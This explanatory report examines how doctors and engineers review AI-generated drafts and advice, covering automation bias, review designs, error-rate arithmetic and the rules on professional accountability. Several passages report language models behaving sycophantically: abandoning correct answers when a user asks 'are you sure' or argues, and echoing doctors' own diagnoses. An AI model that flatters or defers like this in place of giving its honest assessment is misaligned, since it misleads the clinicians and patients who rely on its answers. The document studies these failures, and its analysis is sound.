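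A green light on a wrong recommendation gives the doctor a reason to relax, so the light's benefit depends on how many errors it marks red. Suppose ten recommendations are wrong and doctors catch a third of them, about 3.3, without a light. With a light, suppose they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If seven of the ten errors are marked red, doctors catch 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2 of them. If only two are, doctors catch 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2, slightly fewer than with no light. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure its own before switching the light on.

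### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, and it doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in an online experiment with 199 people, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants replaced an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, they chose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

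People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with two simpler ones that showed the AI's advice with some explanation. But they liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance the most. A hospital that let its doctors vote on the software could easily end up with the version that does the least to prevent overreliance.

The benefit was larger, on average, for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those motivated to do effortful thinking. The people who most need a push to think may therefore gain the least from it. However, the participants weren't professionals, and a poor choice of ingredient harmed nobody.

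Having users answer before they see the AI's output is the easiest of the three designs to put on a checklist. *From tool to teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, suggests that it isn't always an improvement. 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first. Overall scores were 3.0 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), though the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, were 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (1.1 to 16).

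Writing down an answer first didn't make doctors stick to it. Of the 43 who answered before reading the AI's analysis, 14 asked the AI nothing beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed something after reading it.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice. Everett and colleagues measured overall performance with an AI that scored 87% on its own and had no planted errors, so following its advice was usually right. Extra thought helps people reject wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice.

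Suppose that answering first makes doctors reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also four more of every 100 right ones, and that a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, the change in the number of correct decisions per 100 cases is

$$20p - 4(1 - p) = 24p - 4$$

Answering first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 17% of cases. Below that, it lowers accuracy, although it could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it causes. The four-zone framework would likewise reserve this effort for tasks where the doctor has something to add.

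An engineer who works out 45 kNm from statics before she opens the chatbot is also answering first, but she is much less likely to abandon a right answer. If the chatbot disagrees, she can check both calculations for the mistake. A doctor who disagrees with a chatbot about a diagnosis often has no such way to settle it.

### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking an AI to explain itself helps expose its mistakes. The study included 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, including its real errors, in one of three formats.

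| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

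The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself right or wrong.

The last column shows that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with full reasoning as when it came with almost none. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The reasoning format did better partly because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned and in 15 when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also somewhat more likely to accept a correct diagnosis.

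When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They object that this excludes the cases in which AI support made the biggest difference. In a separate analysis adjusting for whether the model was correct, the reasoning format kept its advantage. So reasoning may well help doctors use good advice, but this experiment offers no clear sign that it helps them reject bad advice.

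The list of five diagnoses looks more dangerous because radiologists adopted its first choice at least 63% of the time when that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. The evidence is thin because the figures for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format, and the set of cases differed between formats. The study also used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

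The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful. As with cognitive forcing, a hospital would learn little about safety by asking users which design they preferred.

Reading the chatbot's working has the same limit in engineering. A longer derivation from the wrong beam formula would have given the engineer more correct steps to read without showing that it was the wrong formula.

### Evidence placed beside the answer

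Software can instead show people something to compare the answer with. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 doctors, 25 of them radiologists. Each doctor read 12 chest X-rays. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that it was wrong on a third of them.

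For three of the X-rays, the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis next to four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. For the rest, the doctor saw the diagnosis alone, saw the diagnosis and could choose to view a map highlighting the regions it was based on, or had no AI help.

| What the doctor saw | Doctors' accuracy when the AI was right | Doctors' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
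|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and four comparison images | 69% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and highlighted regions | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

Doctors were most accurate with the comparison images when the AI was right, but the images made no visible difference when it was wrong. Each doctor saw only about one wrong answer in each format, so the figures in the last column are rough. For the comparison images, the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 43%.

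Doctors shown wrong AI predictions got 27% of the X-rays right, while doctors who had no AI got only 24% of the same X-rays right (bottom row). The wrong predictions don't seem to have misled doctors much, because those X-rays were hard to begin with. Without that comparison, the 27% would look like severe automation bias and would support Solomon and colleagues' suggestion that doctors trust AI predictions too much.

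The images may have been the wrong ones for catching errors. If the AI wrongly diagnoses fluid around the lung, the software retrieves four real examples of that condition, and the doctor has to notice that her patient's X-ray doesn't match. Images of the most likely alternative diagnosis would give her a contrast.

A medication record shown beside a draft discharge summary is better evidence than a set of typical X-rays because it concerns the patient being discharged and can directly contradict the draft.

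### Linking each claim to its source

Some tools extend this to the whole text by splitting an answer into claims and linking each one to the passage it supposedly came from. In the pneumonia example, "ECG showed normal sinus rhythm" would be one claim. Its link would lead nowhere or to an ECG request with no result, and a doctor who clicked it would find the fabrication in seconds.

Links to sources make an answer easier to check, but readers may treat them as a substitute for checking. A study by Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random, though trust fell among people who checked them. An experiment that finds only that links raise trust therefore can't show that they improve safety, because links would also raise trust in wrong answers.

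A useful test would plant errors in some claims and count how many people reject those claims with and without links. The links should lower trust in the false claims without lowering trust in the sound ones. Solomon and colleagues cite a survey by Fok and Weld, which similarly found that explanations mostly failed to make people and AI together perform better than either alone, unless the explanation helped people verify the answer.

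Reviewers who carefully clicked every link would still miss some errors. The note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's could link to a sentence in the transcript where someone mentioned the drug. The missing penicillin allergy would have no link, because the draft doesn't mention allergies. To expose omissions, the software would have to list the entries in the record that the draft didn't use. That list could be long, so someone would have to decide which kinds of entry to include.

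### Asking the same model again

Users without any of these tools can still ask the chatbot, "Are you sure?" Di Palma and colleagues warn about this, citing a vignette study in which ten models became less accurate overall after the question (Samsel, Dharma and colleagues, *Too agreeable to be accurate?*, 2026). One explanation, suggested by the study's title, is that models tend to go along with the user. The question hints that the user has doubts but adds no clinical information.

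The model also has nothing new to check its answer against, only the same training and the same text with its first answer added. If it misread the case the first time, it will probably misread it again.

*Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* describes a test in which five models answered 40 questions on subjects such as ethics, communication and patient safety, and were then asked whether they were sure. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 of its answers, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, changed none.

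The paper also reports that about three quarters of o1-preview's changes ended in a wrong answer. If these are exact counts, only one breakdown matches them. The model started with 36 right answers and four wrong ones, then changed 12 answers, including all four wrong ones. It changed eight answers from right to wrong, corrected three, and replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong answer.

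A doctor who adopted the new answers would have been worse off, but one who looked up every changed answer in a textbook would have checked 12 answers and found all four errors. This was a single small test of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The same method would have caught no errors with the other four models, because they repeated their wrong answers along with their right ones, so a "yes" from them was no evidence that an answer was correct.

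Arguing with the model is no more dependable. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions. The models gave way to the user in 58% of cases, moving to a right answer in 44% of cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. Arguing can move a model towards the right answer if the user already knows it, but someone who needs the check doesn't know which answer to argue for.

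Newer models won't necessarily be better at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li that divides self-correction into noticing an error, locating it and fixing it. Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger models did. The stronger models made fewer errors, but those errors were deeper and harder to correct.

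*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the results of self-checking depend on the task, and that models can assess whether an answer meets explicit constraints. By that reasoning, "Does the draft include each of these three drugs?" is a more promising question than "Is the diagnosis right?" But the doctor would have to take the list of drugs from the record, which means supplying outside evidence rather than relying on the model to judge its own output.

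### Asking a different model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first model is wrong in a share p of cases. Let q be the share of those errors that the second model repeats or approves, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly disputes. When the two models agree, the chance that they are both wrong is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1 - p)(1 - f)}$$

If p and f are each 10%, an answer from the first model has a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone checks it.

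| Share of the first model's errors that the second accepts | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | Disputed answers per 100 | Of these, how many were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 18 | 9 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 13 | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

The user sees "both models agree" in both the first and last rows. That agreement is quite reassuring in the first row, but in the last row it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, because the second model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

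Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. Using three model families, as the nudge trial did, is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

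A second model can't catch an error in the input it shares with the first, whichever models the hospital chooses. If an interpreter translates "itching throat" as "burning throat", every model that reads the transcript will find "burning" in it. A second model is more useful when it has evidence the first one lacked. For example, if the first model wrote its draft from a recorded conversation, the second could check that draft against the medication record.

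In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, says that clinicians who use AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". This is too strong as a general rule, because the doctors in the nudge trial did better with ratings from other models. But it is a fair warning against letting a second model approve an answer without a person looking at the source.

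Lange and his colleagues would instead change how the first model behaves, using a framework called BODHI that makes a model more willing to express doubt and ask for missing information. In tests on written cases, the rate of asking a suitable clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97% for one model and from zero to about 74% for another. A question such as "Does she have any allergies?" alerts the doctor to a gap that a confident draft would hide. However, the tests did not measure whether doctors then rejected more wrong answers.

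### What fits on a checklist

A hospital or engineering firm can apply some of these findings immediately with a printed card, but others depend on the company that makes the software.

| Purpose | Item for a checklist | Change to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the AI's | Write down your own diagnosis or figure before you open the chatbot's answer | Hide the answer until the user has entered one |
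| Compare the answer with evidence | Open the source of each dose, result or clause and find the statement in it | Show the source passage beside each claim |
| Find omissions | Start from the record or the brief and find each important entry in the draft | List important entries that the draft doesn't use |
| Get a second opinion | Give the original case to another company's model without the first answer, and look up anything they disagree about | Run several models in the background and show a rating for each answer |

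The first item suits diagnoses and calculations. It makes little sense for a whole discharge summary, since a doctor who writes her own version first has no use for the draft. The doctor should also write her answer on paper and not show it to the AI until it has replied, because the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses and recommended next steps.

The item on second opinions is the hardest to carry out by hand. Pasting a patient's history into another company's chatbot may break privacy rules, and few doctors would do it 20 times a day. Software can get a second opinion on every answer and show it while the doctor is deciding. The nudge trial tested this kind of case-by-case signal, which a printed card can't provide.

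Software can also make a doctor enter her own diagnosis first by hiding the chatbot's answer until she does. With a card, a tired doctor can read the chatbot's answer and then write down "pneumonia" as her own. Even with the software, she can type the first thing that comes to mind, so her entry doesn't prove that she thought about the case.

A checklist should leave out two tempting items. The first is "Ask the AI whether it is sure", because asking can lead the AI to change a right answer to a wrong one. The second is "Check that the AI has explained its reasoning", which a reviewer can tick for a fluent wrong answer as easily as "Check that the answer cites its sources".

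## What a completed checklist can guarantee

A hospital can choose its checklist items well and still not know how many errors get past them. If a share e of the statements in a draft are wrong, and the reviewer's detection rate is d, then

$$\text{residual error rate} = e\,(1 - d)$$

A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a draft leaves 10% of them in the final note. Two hospitals with the same checklist and equally careful doctors can therefore end up with very different numbers of errors in their notes if one starts with worse drafts.

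### Errors left in a 40-sentence note

Take a note of 40 sentences, each with a 1.47% chance of containing something unsupported, which is the rate Asgari and colleagues found. If errors occur independently, the chance that the note contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{40} \approx 45\%$$

If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the error rate per sentence falls to 0.735%, and the chance that at least one error remains is about 26%. If she catches nine in ten, that chance is about 6%. The last column below repeats the calculation for the errors that Asgari and colleagues called major.

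| Share of errors caught | Unsupported sentences left per 1,000 | Notes with at least one left | Notes with at least one major one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 45% | 23% |
| Half | 7.4 | 26% | 12% |
| Nine in ten | 1.5 | 6% | 3% |

These figures are only an illustration. A hospital would have to use its own error rate, which it is unlikely to find in published research. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only two of which tested the model on data from another institution or population.

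Real errors aren't independent either. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of operations to remove clots from brain arteries. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side and 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened, so some sentences were much riskier than others. Errors with a common cause may also come in groups. If they always came in threes, about 18% of the 40-sentence notes would contain any errors before review, but each of those would have at least three.

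Such patterns help whoever writes the checklist. If doctors checked only the side and the vessel against the original report and caught 90% of the errors in those two details, they would catch about 68% of all the hallucinations in that study.

If errors are independent, the number a doctor finds while working through the checklist has almost no effect on the chance that others remain. With a detection rate of one half, a note in which she found nothing has about a 26% chance of still containing an unsupported sentence, compared with about 24% for a note in which she corrected three. If errors tend to come in groups, three corrections are a good reason to reread the rest of the note.

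A single detection rate can also hide large differences between types of error. Asgari and colleagues found about 19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions per 100 notes they checked. Suppose a reviewer reads only the draft and catches 90% of the hallucinations but 10% of the omissions. She misses about 2 hallucinations and 57 omissions, which is more than 70% of the major errors. If a hospital tested her only on hallucinations, it would measure a detection rate of 90%.

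Reviewers introduce errors too. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the correct statements, the error rate after review is

$$e\,(1 - d) + (1 - e)\,f$$

If 1.47% of sentences contain errors and reviewers catch half of them, review stops reducing the number of errors once reviewers introduce errors into about 0.75% of the correct sentences, or one in 134. Few doctors would make that many mistakes when comparing doses with a record, but they might when rewriting sentences from memory.

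### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the errors and together catch 75%. If they miss the same errors, they catch only 50% together, so the second reviewer adds nothing. About 14% of the 40-sentence notes would still contain an unsupported sentence if the misses were independent, compared with 26% if they were identical.

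Putting the reviewers in separate rooms doesn't make their misses independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors are easy to spot, like an invented splint, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard to spot, like a missing allergy, and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches half of the errors overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% in total, so the second reviewer adds nine percentage points instead of the 25 they would add if the misses were independent.

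A second reviewer who works differently can add much more. If she starts from the patient's record instead of the draft, she might catch 90% of the inconspicuous errors and 10% of the conspicuous ones. Like the first reviewer, she catches half of all errors, but together they catch 91% of each kind. A hospital that can afford two reviewers should probably give them different instructions.

Using the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed can produce a serious underestimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, half of them conspicuous, and two reviewers each find 50, 41 of them the same. This method would estimate a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 errors. Since the reviewers found 59 different errors between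 them, the hospital would conclude that they missed about two, when they actually missed 41. The method assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, but errors that are hard for everyone to spot seldom appear on either reviewer's list.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

A hospital could measure its detection rate using copies of old drafts that staff have already checked thoroughly. It would change one detail in some of the copies and record each change. Doctors would then review a mix of altered and unaltered copies in their usual way, and the hospital would count how many planted errors they corrected and how many correct statements they changed. Using copies keeps the planted errors out of real patients' records.

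Suppose doctors catch all of 60 planted wrong doses. Their true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 60 catches in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the doctors catch all 60 planted errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that they miss at most about 5% of such errors. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, the doctors would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. If they missed three of the 60, the limit would be about 12%.

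The limit applies only to the kind of error planted, so a test with 60 wrong doses provides no evidence about missing allergies. If the hospital instead planted 12 errors of each of five kinds, and doctors caught them all, the limit for each kind would be about 22%.

The result also depends on who took the test and when. Sixty errors caught by one careful doctor don't show how well her colleagues would do, and doctors who know they are being tested may read more closely than usual. After the supplier updates the software, it may start to make errors quite unlike the planted ones.

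Despite these limits, a test like this supports a stronger claim than any number of completed checklists. If doctors missed no more than 5% of each kind of unsupported sentence, at most about 3% of the 40-sentence notes would still contain one after review.

### What a day's review costs

In the simulations in *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 drafts a day would spend 90 minutes editing them. If she instead skimmed each one for ten seconds, she would finish in just over three minutes with the same 20 signatures.

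At the rate used above, twenty notes of 40 sentences each would contain about 12 unsupported sentences, and about five of those would be major errors. A doctor who catches half would correct two or three major errors a day, with about 35 minutes of review for each. If a better model made a tenth as many errors and she caught the same share, she would spend nearly six hours on review for each major error she caught. Patients would be much safer, but a manager looking for savings would find it easier to argue for less review.

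A second reader would take another 90 minutes a day. If her misses were independent of the first reader's, she would catch 1.3 more major errors a day, which is about 70 minutes of reading for each. If both readers found the same errors hard to catch, and she raised the share of major errors caught by only nine percentage points, each extra error caught would take more than three hours.

Review time also limits how much time the software can save. Suppose a doctor needs seven minutes to write a note, or 140 minutes for 20 notes. If she reviews AI drafts of those notes in 90 minutes, she saves 50 minutes. If a second reader also spends 90 minutes, the total is 40 minutes more than writing the notes would have taken. Review could take even longer, because the simulations timed editing, and a checklist that sends the doctor to the record for each item may be slower.

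### What doctors take on when they sign

Regulators have mostly focused on who is accountable for the work and have not set a detection rate. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Under its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), physicians are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI, should answer for any harm that results, and must review AI-written records for accuracy. JD Supra notes that the policy is nonbinding, but the boards can discipline doctors under existing rules. Inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

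The policy emphasises the doctor's reasons. If she follows an AI's treatment advice, she should be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If she departs from the advice, she should document her reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. Presumably, a doctor with good reasons can meet her duty even if her decision turns out to be wrong. A checklist containing only ticks would be a weak defence because it doesn't record her reasons.

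The policy calls for the doctor to document her reason only when she departs from the AI's advice. FSMB also wants the record to reflect how she used any AI result, so the difference in documentation is small, but a doctor in a hurry may still find that accepting the advice means less paperwork.

### Messages to patients in California

California gives human review a direct legal effect. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires the messages to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a person. Neither requirement applies if a human healthcare provider reviews the message before the patient receives it, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, a copy of the statute with a summary. The law took effect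 on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

There are good reasons for the California exemption. A doctor who reads a message, corrects it and sends it has adopted it, and a clinic that dislikes disclaimers has an incentive to make sure someone reads the messages. But in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, review cut the average share of replies with an error only from 22% to about 15%. Real drafts probably contain fewer errors than these did, but under the exemption all the replies could have gone out without a disclaimer, and patients would have had less reason to question them.

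LexBlog notes that the law doesn't regulate the content of the messages. Medical boards can act against physicians who break the disclosure rule, but the accuracy of a message still falls under the doctor's ordinary professional duties.

### Oversight by design in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts more of the duty on the company that makes the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the causes of that bias that lie in a system's design and the context in which people use it. It also discusses how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce. Research from before chatbots supports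 the concern, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates for it:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Machinery is now regulated separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

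Many drafting tools may not come under Article 14. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a regulated product, but the regulation's recitals exclude from that definition systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A chatbot that drafts an engineer's calculations probably falls outside the definition, but a diagnostic tool sold as a medical device could well come under the Act.

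### Responsible charge in engineering

Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's duty to direct and answer for work issued under her name. North Carolina's engineering licensing board applies this duty to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). State rules already bar engineers from sealing a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. An engineer who uses AI must also control the data that goes into it and be able to reproduce the output without AI. She should keep records of inputs, outputs and validation, and should not use AI for work in which she isn't already competent.

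An engineer may be able to reproduce a result without ever doing so. If she knows statics, she can work out the correct 45 kNm for the 6 m beam, but if she never does the calculation, the chatbot's 30 kNm goes out under her seal. Under the guidelines, engineers should review and validate AI output regularly, but they don't have to do a second calculation each time.

Under NSPE's definition, a checklist completed at the end of a job can't by itself establish responsible charge. The definition requires active engagement from conception to completion and excludes engineers who only review documents after someone else has prepared them. In NSPE's ethics case, the board found that the engineer who gave AI-generated plans a cursory review had not maintained responsible charge, and that this was unethical.

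The same engineer had also used AI to draft a report and checked its key facts thoroughly against journal articles. The board was satisfied with that review but still faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. An engineer who signs a report therefore has duties beyond checking its accuracy.

The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC, 2024) mentions "independent review by the person in responsible charge" as one form of quality control. It is hard for one person to be in responsible charge and also review the work independently, because an engineer who has directed the work from the start shares its assumptions. A firm that wants both needs a second engineer, and the record should show which of them did what.

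### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can end up like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, although the way to recover from a stall is to lower it. Elish describes several things that made this mistake more likely:

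- The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly.
- The control sticks gave neither pilot any feeling of what the other was doing.
- When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose set it off again.
- Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

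American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Headlines blamed human error, though the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public after months of investigation.

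A doctor who signs 20 AI drafts a day usually didn't choose the software or her schedule. By Elish's reasoning, whether it is fair to blame her for an error depends on what she could know and control. She could have checked a dose against the medication record if the hospital gave her the time, but she could not have known that an interpreter had turned "itching" into "burning". Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so a court or medical board might judge either case differently. Green similarly complains that oversight rules let agencies and vendors avoid blame.

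Supporters of personal responsibility reasonably reply that clear responsibility makes people careful. If nobody in particular answers for a note, everyone can assume that someone else has checked it. A doctor whose licence is at stake has a reason to open the record, and to complain if she doesn't have time. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

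This reply is most convincing when reviewers miss errors through lack of effort. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the people who missed a silent defect had done extra checks and were confident in the result. More pressure might have made them spend longer, but they still wouldn't have known which requirement to test. Fear of blame could also stop doctors from reporting errors they missed, and the hospital needs those reports to learn how well its review works.

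Responsibility can still motivate people if each party answers for what it controls. The doctor would answer for the comparisons she signed for. The hospital would answer for choosing the software, allowing enough time and measuring the detection rate, and the supplier would answer for errors in the drafts. Some professional bodies have taken similar positions. FSMB wants hospitals that select AI tools to give doctors training and reports on the tools' performance. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

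### Three claims that a signed checklist can seem to prove

It takes separate evidence to show that someone recorded the steps, that someone is answerable for the output, and that the output is correct, even though a signed checklist can look like proof of all three.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the steps | Ticks, times and initials | Whether anyone carried out the steps, and whether they could have exposed the error |
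| Someone is answerable | A signature, backed by law or professional rules | Whether she had the time and information to check |
| The output is correct | A comparison with the record or an independent calculation | Errors in the record or the inputs, and errors the check doesn't cover |

Suppose the doctor in the pneumonia example ticks all five items and signs, but never looks for the ECG result. The steps are on record and she is answerable, but the summary still contains an invented result. An unsigned draft might also be entirely correct.

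A hospital can make a completed checklist more informative by asking the doctor for something she has to look up. Instead of ticking "compared the doses", she could copy the dose of each high-risk drug from the medication record. She might still not compare it with the draft, but an auditor could later see whether the two differed. If the hospital also kept a log of corrections, it could see which errors its software keeps making.

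The statement the doctor signs should cover only what she can know. She can truthfully sign "I compared these items with the record and corrected the differences I found." If she instead signed "This summary is accurate" on 20 notes a day of 40 sentences each, and caught half of the unsupported sentences, she would sign a false statement about five times a day.
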